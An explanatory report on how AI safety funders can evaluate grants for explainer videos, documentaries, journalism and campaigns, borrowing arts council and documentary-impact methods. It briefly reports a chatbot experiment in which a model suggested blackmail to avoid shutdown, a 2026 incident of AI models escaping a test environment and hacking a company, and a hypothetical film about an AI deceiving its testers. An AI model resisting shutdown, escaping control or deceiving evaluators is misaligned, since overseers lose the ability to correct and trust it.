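# How AI Safety Funders Can Evaluate Public Outreach and Cultural Grants

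## What AI safety funders pay for when they fund outreach and culture

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Some people in the field fear human extinction if we lose control of systems more capable than ourselves. Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of this work. Besides research groups and think tanks, they now fund explainer videos, documentaries, journalism, songs and advertising campaigns for the general public. These grants are hard to evaluate because a film may influence a million people slightly or a dozen people a great deal, and the funder will meet almost none of them. The funder ultimately wants to lower the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can measure that change afterwards.

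AI safety donors focused on elite institutions before they turned to the public. Over the past decade, technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take extinction risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government, but did much less to change public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships.

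### The kinds of grant

Funding for animated explainers can grow quickly. In November 2021, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made two grants totalling $285,000 to Rational Animations. This YouTube channel covers AI risk, rationality and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good). Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,000,000 in May 2023. For the next grant, it originally recommended €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million) over two years, about ten times the first sum. Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2023)* lists three Coefficient grants to Kurzgesagt, a much larger science channel, between December 2021 and May 2023. Together they were worth $7.3 million and funded video production, translation and short-form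 clips. Some organisations make explainers themselves, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours does with its AI in Context videos.

Documentaries and fiction reach people who would never look for a video about AI risk. *The AI Doc*, in which director Daniel Roher questions AI experts while expecting his first child, came to Netflix and other streaming services in September 2026. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, announced a $250,000 grant for storytelling more broadly in May 2026. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is meant to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media".

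Journalism grants can pay for reporting, as Tarbell's journalism fund does, or for services that support it. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* records a $288,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in August 2023 for an office that put journalists in touch with AI safety experts.

Creator programmes fund video makers to reach the audiences they already have. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted in that time dealt with AI's impact on society. The article in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the fellowship's closing event in Berkeley. FLI runs a "digital media accelerator" that had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, buys sponsored videos. The videos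 on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

Art and music projects are usually smaller and more speculative. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, a group of musicians and theatre artists sought money for a song about AI risk, a music video and a short documentary about making them. The song began as an entry to a creative contest, Keep The Future Human, which required entrants to submit a plan for distributing their work, as many arts competitions do not. In October 2025, the Ford Foundation approved $710,144 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for exposing bias in facial recognition, to do research and raise awareness of AI's harms "through creative science communication projects". Ford's interest in AI comes from its concern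 with social justice, but it has the same difficulty as the safety funders in finding out what its grants achieved.

Mass campaigns cost the most. FLI's Protect What's Human campaign "could spend up to $8 million", according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). It starts in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a six- to seven-figure sum in each state. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched three initiatives within about a week to mobilise creators, the music industry and others (Center for AI Safety, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a campaign from that month, as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI. Its backers include YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, such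 as Kurzgesagt and Mark Rober, who has 83 million. The public record doesn't show whether Kurzgesagt's earlier grants influenced its decision to sign.

### Why more money is expected

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year. Berger, its chief executive, estimated in an interview that new philanthropic giving could reach roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public as planned (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and it assumes that donors would give away a tenth of those assets each year.

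The figure is a projection, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, and nobody has pledged the money. It also covers every cause the new donors might choose. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) mentions bed nets, eye surgery and shrimp welfare as well as AI safety. Berger said that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will receive. Still, if one dollar in a thousand went to public outreach on AI, that would be $40 million a year, five times the ceiling of FLI's state campaign.

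### What the grants are for

Two grants for similar videos can serve quite different ends, and a number that suits one end can mislead about another.

General awareness is the simplest thing these funders pay for. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public". A funder who wants to close that gap should measure how many people have heard of a risk and can roughly describe it, before and after the work appears. Reaching many people matters much more here than giving them a deep understanding.

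For public demand to influence policy, people have to do something politicians will notice. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says that "Governments won't act without seeing how much the public cares". It asks signers for a postal code so that each signature can go to the right representative, and the Center for AI Safety is to deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Funders can count signatures, letters and calls by district, but the counts don't show lawmakers what people want protection from. Three creators who signed all endorsed a global slowdown, but for different reasons. One gave protecting the environment as a reason, another AI-generated misinformation, and a third the July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company.

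The stated purpose of the first Rational Animations grants was recruitment. Open Philanthropy had asked for outreach that would draw more people into the community trying to prevent global catastrophes. Its later call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, also aims to increase the number of careers devoted to these problems. A video with five thousand views could do more for this goal than one with ten million, if three of its viewers became good researchers. Funders should therefore look at applications to training programmes, jobs taken, and what new entrants say about how they joined the field.

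Funders who want better-informed debate need a different standard. The grantmakers Rose and Bergal say they want books, documentaries, podcasts and videos that offer "thoughtful evidence-based discussion" of advanced AI and its risks. To judge that, a funder has to check the work for accuracy and test what the audience understood. This goal can conflict with raising awareness. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A funder of awareness would count that as a success, but a funder of informed debate would want to know what those viewers now think the experiment found. Work can also misstate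 its funder's own position. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* calls it "currently unclear" whether the changes AI brings will go well or poorly, so a film funded by Coefficient Giving would misstate its funder's view if it left the audience certain of doom.

Lasting change in norms is the most ambitious goal and takes the longest to show. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders appear in *The AI Doc*, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that it hopes the film will help build public pressure that "shifts culture, law, and incentives". Surveys repeated over many years can detect a shift in what people consider acceptable. But hundreds of other films, news stories and accidents will also have influenced people by then, so estimating one grant's share of the change is close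 to guesswork.

### From a grant to lower risk

All five goals depend on a similar chain of events. A grant pays for a piece of work, people pay attention to it, some of them change their minds, some of those act, and their actions make a catastrophe less likely. When a funder states the steps by which it expects a grant to lead to its final goal, evaluators call them a *theory of change*. An *output* is what the grant directly produces, such as a film, an article or an exhibition. An *outcome* is a change in what people know, believe or do that follows from an output. The Frame Fellowship's 60% rule is a condition on outputs, since creators could meet it without changing anyone's mind. A view count doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it shows that a film was played but not whether it affected the viewer.

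Suppose a foundation gives $150,000 for a twelve-minute animated film about how an AI system might deceive the people testing it. The film ends with a call to action, asking viewers to write to their representative in support of a bill that would require outside testing of AI systems. Half a million people watch it on YouTube, some more than once.

| Link in the chain | What the funder can observe | What the funder cannot observe |
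|---|---|---|
| Money to output | The finished film, its cost, and any errors that experts find in it | Whether the studio would have raised the money elsewhere |
| Output to attention | 800,000 views averaging 4.5 minutes, or 60,000 hours | How closely people watched, and what they would have watched instead |
| Attention to changed belief | In an experiment with paid participants, support for outside testing 6 percentage points higher among those who saw the film | Whether the YouTube audience, who chose to click, moved by as much |
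| Changed belief to action | 300 letters sent through the film's link | Conversations, votes and career choices that leave no record |
| Action to lower risk | Whether the bill passes | Whether the letters swayed anyone, and whether the law makes a catastrophe less likely |

More spending could fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. The foundation could survey real viewers, or contact the experiment's participants again a year later. Spending can't fill the gap in the last row, because the foundation would need to compare the world with the law to the same world without it. A video can also get many views without persuading the people who watch it. Even the presenter may not be persuaded. Hank Green, the presenter behind SciShow, made the paid episode with ControlAI, yet in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer he wrote that he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would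 kill us. The field has tried to account for some of this with the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), which weights each minute of viewing by who watches, how well the message comes across and how far the funder agrees with it.

Several entries in that column concern the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the foundation had not made the grant. Most of the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views, for example, probably came from people who would have watched SciShow that week whatever the subject, so ControlAI paid to change the topic for an existing audience. That may be well worth funding, but it is different from reaching 1.8 million new viewers. Likewise, some of the imagined film's 300 letter-writers would have written anyway, especially in a year like 2026, when public concern about AI was rising for many other reasons.

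The foundation also has to judge the whole chain before any of it exists. Coefficient Giving expects to decide most applications to its AI capacity-building programme within three months, according to the listing *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, and few films go from proposal to audience that fast. What it can do in advance is write the chain as a multiplication:

reduction in risk = people reached × share who change their minds × share of those who act × reduction in risk per action

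For the imagined film, the first three terms give 500,000 × 6% × 1% = 300 letters. This estimate applies the experiment's result to a different audience, leaves out the counterfactual, and treats every letter as equal, though one from a senator's old friend might outweigh the rest. The last term is even less certain. If one letter lowers the chance of catastrophe by somewhere between one in a billion and one in a hundred billion, the estimate for the whole film spans a factor of a hundred, and a perfect audience survey would barely narrow that range.

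ControlAI posted a funding plan titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A reader objected that the only support for the headline was a footnote that read, "The probabilities are produced mostly by gut feeling." ControlAI changed the title, and the reader, who thought the plan itself reasonable, withdrew the objection. Under the original title, each percentage point of probability would cost $5 million a year. If the true chance were 1%, it would cost $50 million a year, and ControlAI's view counts would be the same.

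## How arts councils judge cultural work

Arts councils are public bodies that pass government money to theatres, museums, orchestras and artists. They have evaluated cultural work for far longer than AI safety funders have. Arts Council England dates from 1946 and spent £731 million in 2024–25. Its methods are strongest for judging the first results of a grant, such as whether the money produced good work that an audience valued. *Towards a balanced scorecard* points out that the Council's assessors had to consider artistic quality, innovation and artistic development, while the Treasury, which controls public spending, wanted proof of value for money to the public. Much of the trouble in English arts evaluation comes from trying to satisfy both demands with the same evidence.

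### From application to award

An expert panel is a group of people who know a field and jointly recommend which applications to fund. The funder publishes its criteria, and applicants explain how they would meet them. A few panel members then read each application and score it independently. When the panel meets, those members defend their scores, and everyone can revise their scores. The funder then ranks the applications and funds them from the top until the money runs out, often with adjustments so that the winners aren't all of one kind.

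The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asks reviewers to score each application from 1 (best) to 9, then averages the panel's final scores and multiplies by ten. An application scoring 20 may be funded while one scoring 23 is not. In a panel of ten, that gap amounts to three reviewers each scoring the second application one point worse.

Arts Council England gives more weight to the adjustments. Margaret Hodge, a former culture minister, led an independent review of the Council, published in December 2025. She reports in *Arts Council England* that about 1,700 organisations applied in the last main funding round, and 985 won places in the "National Portfolio", sharing £445 million a year. Each applicant had to show how it would serve the outcomes and principles in the Council's ten-year strategy, Let's Create. Five area councils chose among the applications,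 first using assessments of each one and then balancing the selection by art form, place, diversity and size. A national council reviewed the whole list and made every decision above £1 million itself.

Hodge saw the papers and praised the care behind them, but still couldn't work out why the Council had cut English National Opera's funding and the touring grants for Welsh National Opera and Glyndebourne at the same time. Each cut might look defensible alone, but all of them affected opera. The Council had panels of artform experts until the late 1990s. Hodge wants to bring them back, with artists who serve for at most five years and advise on applications but don't decide them.

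### How often reviewers agree

The best measurements of agreement between reviewers come from research funding rather than the arts. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had a second set of reviewers assess 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation. The new reviews would have reversed roughly a quarter of the decisions, compared with about half for a coin toss.

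Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) repeatedly resampled the scores that Australian panels had given 2,705 medical research proposals, to imitate panels with slightly different members. They found that 9% of the proposals won funding every time and 61% never did. The other 29% won or lost depending on which scores were drawn.

Pier and colleagues got a bleaker result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. But all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the reviewers were choosing among good proposals. Agreement would probably have been higher if the sample had included some very weak ones.

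Discussion doesn't fix this as well as it seems to. In an earlier study from the same project, four panels discussed the same pool of applications. Agreement rose within each panel after discussion but fell between panels. A panel can therefore be confident in a consensus that another panel wouldn't have reached.

Adding reviewers helps, at a known rate. Call the reliability of one reviewer *r*, meaning the expected correlation between one reviewer's scores and another's. The reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers is then:

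reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) estimated *r* at about 0.15 for the quality of proposals to the Australian Research Council. At that level, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.35, five give 0.47 and ten give 0.64. Ten experts are expensive, and their combined judgment still leaves a lot to chance. So a funder can trust a panel to remove the clearly weak applications, but shouldn't rely much on its ranking of those near the cut-off. Some research funders, including the British Academy, now draw lots among applications that reviewers consider good enough.

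### Scoring quality with the Impact and Insight Toolkit

A panel judges the plan for a work, and Arts Council England uses a standard survey system to judge the finished work. The system began in Western Australia, where the state's culture department commissioned consultants in 2011 to find a way of measuring the value of art in itself, apart from any economic or social benefit. Their work grew into Culture Counts, a software platform for collecting ratings. Arts organisations in Manchester adapted the questions, and in 2015–16 the Council paid for a national test. *Quality Metrics National Test* (Knell and Whitaker, 2016) describes the test in detail; Knell had helped to design the system. The Council launched the system as the Impact and Insight Toolkit in 2019, according to Culture Counts' *Custom Dashboards*.

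The test asked three groups about each event. "Self" assessors were the people who made or staged it, "peers" were other professionals in the field, and the "public" was the audience. All three rated nine statements, each standing for one dimension of quality:

- concept (it was an interesting idea)
- presentation (it was well produced)
- distinctiveness (it was different from things I had experienced before)
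- captivation (it held my attention)
- challenge (it was thought-provoking)
- enthusiasm (I would come to something like this again)
- local impact (it matters that it is happening here)
- relevance (it had something to say about the world)
- rigour (it was well thought through)

Makers and peers also rated risk, originality and excellence. Everyone answered by moving a slider, which the system recorded as a number from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), with 0.5 as neutral.

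The makers filled in the survey before and after the event. Their first answers record what they intended, so a theatre can put on a cosy Christmas show, predict a low score for challenge, and count a low score as success. Knell and Whitaker care about how closely the responses of peers and the public match the makers' predictions, and insist that the scores are "not a clapometer". The Toolkit keeps this design. Arts Council England requires its Creative People and Places programmes, which work in areas where few people take part in the arts, to have at least one staff member record the creative intentions beforehand and a representative sample of the audience or participants respond afterwards.

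Suppose the makers of the twelve-minute film about a deceptive AI system show it to 200 people at a festival. The scores below are invented.

| Dimension | Makers before | Makers after | Peers | Public | Public minus makers before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captivation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Challenge | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.74 | +0.14 |
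| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Originality | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.45 | not asked | – |

The audience enjoyed the film as much as the makers had hoped and found it as relevant. They found it much less thought-provoking than the makers had intended, and the makers' own score for this fell after the screening. Perhaps the film explained its argument so fully that viewers had nothing left to work out. The public found it fresher than the makers expected, probably because the makers had spent a year with it. The peers, who have seen other films about AI, didn't think it broke new ground. A director could use these scores in the next edit, but the funder can't tell from them whether the 200 people now understand how an AI system could deceive its testers. A film that misled them about this could have earned the same scores.

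The national test produced 374 usable evaluations and about 19,800 public responses. Public scores came within 5% of the makers' predictions on seven of the nine shared dimensions, and Knell and Whitaker concluded that the organisations had largely met their creative intentions. But that comparison uses averages across all the events, which could match even if half the venues overestimated their audiences' response and half underestimated it.

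Peers were harder to recruit than audiences. The organisations obtained 921 peer assessments against a target of 2,250. They also chose which events to evaluate and invited the peers themselves. At 23 events, assessors appointed by the Arts Council answered the same questions as the invited peers. The two groups' averages were similar, but the Council's assessors spread their scores more widely for distinctiveness, originality, risk and excellence. The sample is too small to establish why, but an obvious possibility is that people are reluctant to give a very low mark to a colleague who invited them.

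### Objections to standard quality scores

*Accounting for quality* (Gilmore, Glow and Johanson, 2017) examined what users thought of Culture Counts in two trials, one in Manchester and one in the Australian state of Victoria. The Victorian research alone involved 54 interviews. Users liked how simple the survey was and how professional the results looked in reports to funders. But in both places they said it mostly confirmed what they already believed. One Manchester participant said, "I don't think it told us anything we wouldn't have known."

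Defenders can answer that it is useful to confirm a manager's hunch, and some of the galleries had previously relied on comments in visitor books. But agreement between makers, peers and public is weaker evidence than the Manchester Museum took it to be. The museum found agreement on six of nine measures and saw this as a sign that it was approaching the truth. Its staff, their professional friends and the people who choose to visit may agree because they share a taste, and the survey doesn't reach anyone who stayed at home. Gilmore and colleagues similarly argue that a policy system tends to favour art forms that already get funding if potential audiences are left out and questions about value are put in funders' language.

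The survey's wording and the people who run it matter too. Some users thought the statements invited positive answers. An Indigenous festival organiser in Victoria worried that older, mostly white volunteers were surveying a young and diverse audience. Small organisations struggled to find people to run the surveys or analyse the results, and people who learned to do this work often left. During the English national test, 14% of the staff in charge of the system at their organisations left or lost their posts within seven months.

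*Counting Culture to Death* (Phiddian, Meyrick, Barnett and Maltby, 2017) opposes scores of this kind altogether, arguing that they invite political manipulation and take time and money from cultural organisations without proven benefit. The developers reply that the scores are meant to start a conversation and that the arts sector wrote the questions. Users in the two trials weren't much troubled by numerical ratings, partly because they expected these to be one source of evidence among many.

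The critics have a point in England, however. In 2016 the Council announced that the system would be compulsory for its larger grantees, but dropped the plan after complaints. It launched the Toolkit in 2019, and by 2021 Arts Council England's *Impact and Insight Toolkit* page referred to funding conditions for its two better-funded bands of organisations. A tool for private reflection is no longer purely private when a grant depends on using it, even if nobody at the Council ranks theatres by score.

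### Why arts evaluations rarely report failure

Arts organisations want evidence partly to defend their budgets, which shapes what they look for. François Matarasso's *Use or Ornament?* (1997), one of the most influential British studies of participation in the arts, listed 50 social benefits, from new friendships to greater confidence. It drew on questionnaires in which large majorities of participants reported such changes.

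Paola Merli criticized Matarasso's study in 2002. It had no comparison group and no measurements from before the projects began, so he couldn't tell what the projects had caused. He relied on people who had chosen to join an arts project, and enjoyed it, to say afterward whether it had done them good. Merli also found conclusions that the data didn't support. Matarasso disputed the critique in a 2003 reply, *Smoke and Mirrors*, but the study still had no comparison group. An AI safety funder that asks a film's fans whether it changed their minds would have the same problem.

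In *On Bullshit in Cultural Policy Practice and Research* (2009), the cultural policy scholar Eleonora Belfiore examines why weak claims survived. She borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of the bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. One of her examples is Chris Smith, Britain's culture secretary from 1997 to 2001, who later acknowledged using whatever arguments would work on the Treasury. Belfiore uses the term "defensive instrumentalism" for the wider habit of justifying the arts by their usefulness to other policies for fear of cuts. The incentive to exaggerate comes from the funding system, so hiring more honest evaluators would only partly remove it.

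Some current guidance on evaluating arts work treats evaluation partly as advocacy. Suffolk County Council (2024) issued guidance on a toolkit meant to help cultural organisations with "making the case" for culture. The council begins its explanation of why grantees should evaluate with "We all know that arts and culture work", though it then concedes that an evaluation won't always show this. In Without Walls' *Make it Count*, a post about evaluating outdoor arts festivals, the consultancy Indigo calls it vital to create "success stories" for funders, and also urges organisers to use the results to improve their programmes. A grantee can in principle do both, but one with a small evaluation budget and a renewal application due soon will usually put the success story first.

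Leila Jancovich and David Stevenson's *Failures in Cultural Participation* (2023) draws on conversations with policymakers, arts workers and participants across the UK. These people could readily describe projects that had gone wrong, but they seldom did so in published evaluations because they feared for their funding and reputations. Funders also had reasons to prefer good news. As a result, the sector kept repeating projects that hadn't drawn in the people they were for. Jancovich and Stevenson suggest judging separate aspects of a project and asking for whom each one succeeded or failed. For example, an art project might delight its participants but reach only people who already went to galleries.

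Most of these reports could mislead without saying anything false. A grantee can pick its best event, survey only the people who stayed to the end and leave out the target it missed. The Cultural Development Network's *More about measuring outcomes of cultural activity* notes that arts organisations have traditionally counted attendance on the assumption that attending is good for people, with little regard for neutral or negative outcomes. Evaluations will not report harm unless they include questions that could reveal it.

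### Different evidence and fewer forms

The Cultural Value Project, which Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council ran from 2012, tried to rethink cultural value by starting with people's experience of art. In *Understanding the value of arts & culture* (2016), Crossick and Kaszynska put "the reflective individual" first in their account of that value. They argued that art can help people think about themselves and about lives unlike their own, which may in turn lead to civic effects. They opposed treating randomised experiments as the best evidence for every question. They called for a mixture of methods from the social sciences and humanities, each held to its own standards of rigour, and for more attention to effects that take years to appear.

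This kind of evidence suits questions such as what a film meant to someone and why. It is less useful to a funder choosing between two films, because a detailed account of one viewer's experience doesn't show how many others shared it. The two kinds of evidence work well in sequence, since long interviews with a dozen viewers can reveal an effect nobody had thought to ask about, which a larger study can then measure.

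Hodge's review instead examined what the existing measurement was for, and called the Council's reporting requirements "not fit for purpose". In the last round, a small museum had to supply the same information as a large theatre. Larger organisations employed staff just to deal with Council applications, and smaller ones paid consultants, so grant money was spent on applying for grants. Many grantees doubted that the Council used all the data it collected. Rejected applicants got too little feedback to know whether to try again.

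Hodge also reports that when the strategy rewarded particular social goals, organisations of every kind set up programmes for young people, and many of these programmes were poor. The head of one respected organisation that specialised in such work told the review that the real experts had lost out. A funder of AI outreach could cause the same problem by giving extra marks for a call to action or for reaching teenagers, because applicants with no particular talent for either would add them to their proposals.

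Hodge's main remedy is to let each organisation state its unique contribution and propose the indicators on which it expects the Council to judge it, after which the two would negotiate. The UK government's *Government response to the recommendations from the independent review of Arts Council England*, from March 2026, accepts every recommendation. Civil Society's *Arts Council England to simplify application processes after critical review* reports funding of up to £8 million for simpler systems.

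The following month, in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Darren Henley, the Council's chief executive, said that organisations receiving less than £1 million already had much less monitoring. The Council will also no longer ask for detailed three-year activity plans before deciding to fund an organisation. The next round runs for five years from April 2028, according to Artlyst's *Arts Council England Explains New Criteria For National Portfolio Applications*, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether negotiated indicators are better. They should produce more relevant data, but they also make grantees harder to compare and tempt applicants to choose targets they know they can hit.

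### Putting a price on culture

The Treasury can't tell from any of this whether a museum is worth more than a bypass, so economists try to express the benefits of both in money. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport has worked on this since 2021 through its Culture and Heritage Capital programme, which treats buildings, collections and performances as assets that yield benefits over time. One of its methods is *contingent valuation*, which uses surveys to put a price on things people don't normally buy.

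The researcher describes a specific good, such as keeping a free museum open, and a believable way of paying for it, such as an entry fee, a donation or a small rise in tax. Respondents then give the most they would pay, or say yes or no to a sum that varies from one person to the next. Good surveys remind people of their budgets and of the other things they could spend the money on. Researchers usually estimate separate averages for users and non-users, since someone who never visits a museum may still want it to exist:

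total value = (users × average payment per user) + (non-users × average payment per non-user)

*Measuring Our Value* (2004), an early and much-quoted British study commissioned by the British Library, put the library's value at £363 million a year, about 4.4 times its public funding of £83 million. Only £59 million of that was value to direct users, and the other £304 million was value to the wider public. The case for the library therefore rested mainly on what people said they would pay for something they didn't use directly.

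Such answers can be unreliable because respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. The answers may also hardly change with the quantity at stake. In an American study, Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have been expressing concern for birds in general. This would be a serious problem in a survey about catastrophic risk, where a funder needs to know whether a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million or one in a billion.

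The larger problem for outreach is that contingent valuation measures what people would pay for what they believe they are getting. Suppose half a million people watch the $150,000 film, and a survey finds that they would have paid 40 cents each. The film is then worth $200,000 to its audience and passes the test. The result is the same whether the testing bill succeeds or fails, and whether the bill is good or bad. If the film changes a senator's mind, the benefit or harm goes to millions of people who have never heard of the film and can't put a price on it. Viewers might also pay less for a film that persuades them of something frightening than for one that leaves them comfortable.

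An economist could instead ask people how much they would pay to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the questions were carefully designed, the answers might help estimate the monetary value of lowering that risk, but not the value of one film's contribution to lowering it.

### What an AI safety funder can use

Panels transfer fairly well to AI safety funding if the funder asks them about things they can see. An animator can judge whether a script will hold attention, and an AI researcher can judge whether it is accurate. It makes sense to keep these two scores separate under any rubric, because combining them could give a beautiful film with a false central claim an average score. Neither expert is well placed to predict what a nineteen-year-old with no interest in AI will believe after watching. The funder should choose the reviewers itself, collect their scores before they talk, and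 pay for extra reviewers only when an application is near the funding cutoff.

The Toolkit's most useful idea is to have makers write down what they expect before the audience arrives. An AI safety funder can do the same with different questions. Before release, the makers of the film might predict that 60% of viewers will be able to explain why a system could behave well in a test and badly afterwards. If only 35% can, the makers and the funder learn that the film fell short of the prediction, and the result would be hard to present as a success. The survey would need to include people who hadn't chosen to watch, as well as fans. Knell and Whitaker's analysis reports the median response, but for a recruitment grant the funder should focus on the few viewers who change careers.

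Grantees will only report a bad result if it won't jeopardize their future funding. A funder could pay for the evaluation separately, have someone other than the grantee run it, and say in the contract that an honest failure won't count against the next application. The funder then has to keep that promise, which may be uncomfortable when the failure is expensive.

Arts councils are willing to let the people who make the work decide its purpose, but AI safety funders can't do the same. Henley told the committee that the Council never tells an artistic director what to put on the stage. Even so, many people complained to Hodge that its strategy tried to change society when it should have helped artists make great art. AI safety funders do want to change society, so they can't count a grant as a success just because the film was excellent and its makers achieved what they set out to do. They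 can, and often should, leave the script alone, but they have to decide for themselves what the film is supposed to change.

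## How foundations evaluate films, journalism and advocacy

Documentary funders often ask a film team to write down, before release, what the film should change and who has the power to change it. The best-known method comes from Doc Society, a nonprofit. More than 55,000 filmmakers and campaigners use its free Impact Field Guide, which it revised in 2019.

### Impact campaigns and their indicators

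An impact campaign is the work a team does around a film, such as private screenings for legislators or lesson plans for schools, to get a particular result. Doc Society distinguishes four kinds of result: changing minds, changing behaviours, building communities, and changing structures such as laws and company policies. For each goal, the team writes down the film's message, the people who could bring the goal about, the kind of change involved and the tasks that might get those people to act. One goal in the plan for *The End of the Line*, a 2009 film about overfishing, was to create marine reserves. The people who could bring this about were politicians and wealthy individuals, and the task was to get them to see the film.

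The team then chooses indicators, which are observable signs of progress toward a goal, and records a baseline before release. If the goal is to change minds, the team might survey audiences before and after a screening. If the goal is to change structures, it searches the public record for lawmakers who cite the film, court cases that mention it, or companies that change their suppliers. Doc Society warns teams not to confuse reach with impact, and tells them to drop any question whose answer wouldn't change what they do next.

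This advice helped the team behind *The End of the Line*, who at first wanted signatures for a ban on fishing bluefin tuna. In a survey at two London launch screenings, the share of the audience committed to buying sustainable fish rose from 43% to 84%. Around the same time, the sandwich chain Pret A Manger changed its fish sourcing after its founder saw a preview. The team then shifted its focus to shoppers and companies. The survey couldn't show how many people later bought different fish, but it was good enough to choose the campaign's next target.

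The same indicators are weaker as proof of success. Nearly all the ones Doc Society suggests describe good news, such as a surge in letters or a rise in donations, so a team that works down the list will collect mostly good news. Doc Society's account of *The Invisible War*, a 2012 documentary about rape in the US military, has this problem. Some of the film's influence is well documented, because policymakers said publicly that it had affected their decisions. But Doc Society also writes that 35 pieces of legislation passed "in the wake of the film", and counts Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Military Justice Improvement Act among them. It says Gillibrand handed out DVDs of the film to win support for the bill, but the Senate blocked it in 2014.

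Most studies of documentary impact have counted viewers and press coverage, according to the Center for Media & Social Impact (2026), a research centre at American University. It published four studies that used other methods, including an analysis of nearly 80,000 tweets and research on 50 community screenings in 17 states. In one study, 83% of people at screenings of *unseen*, a film about an undocumented student with a disability, said it made them think differently about an important issue. These people had chosen to attend, so the figure has the same weakness as Matarasso's surveys of arts participants.

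### The "Food, Inc." study

People who watch documentaries about food probably shopped at farmers' markets more than average before they saw one. A funder who compares viewers with everyone else will therefore credit the film with habits its viewers already had. Blakley, Huang and colleagues at the University of Southern California's Norman Lear Center tried to avoid this error in *Changing Appetites Changing Minds*, their study of *Food, Inc.*, a 2009 documentary about industrial farming in the United States. Participant Media, which had co-financed the film, paid for the study, but the Center designed and published it independently.

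The researchers shared a survey through Participant's websites, social media accounts and email list between November 2010 and April 2011. They described it as a survey about Participant's films in general, so that people who hadn't seen *Food, Inc.* would answer too. Of the 22,489 people who responded, 15,157 answered every question the researchers needed for the comparison.

They then looked for traits that predicted having seen the film, and found 17. Viewers were more likely to be Democrats, for example, and to have seen *An Inconvenient Truth*. From these traits the researchers calculated a *propensity score* for each person, which is the estimated probability that someone with those traits would have seen the film. They paired each viewer with a non-viewer who had a similar score, and discarded everyone they couldn't pair. This left 708 viewers and 708 non-viewers:

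estimated effect = average result among viewers − average result among matched non-viewers

Viewers knew more than non-viewers about genetically modified corn and were more likely to shop at farmers' markets and to urge friends and family to learn about food safety. Among the people least likely to have seen the film, viewers were more likely than non-viewers to support campaigns for safer food, which Blakley and colleagues took as a sign that the film had won converts. The published summary reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, so a funder can't use it to calculate the cost per changed habit.

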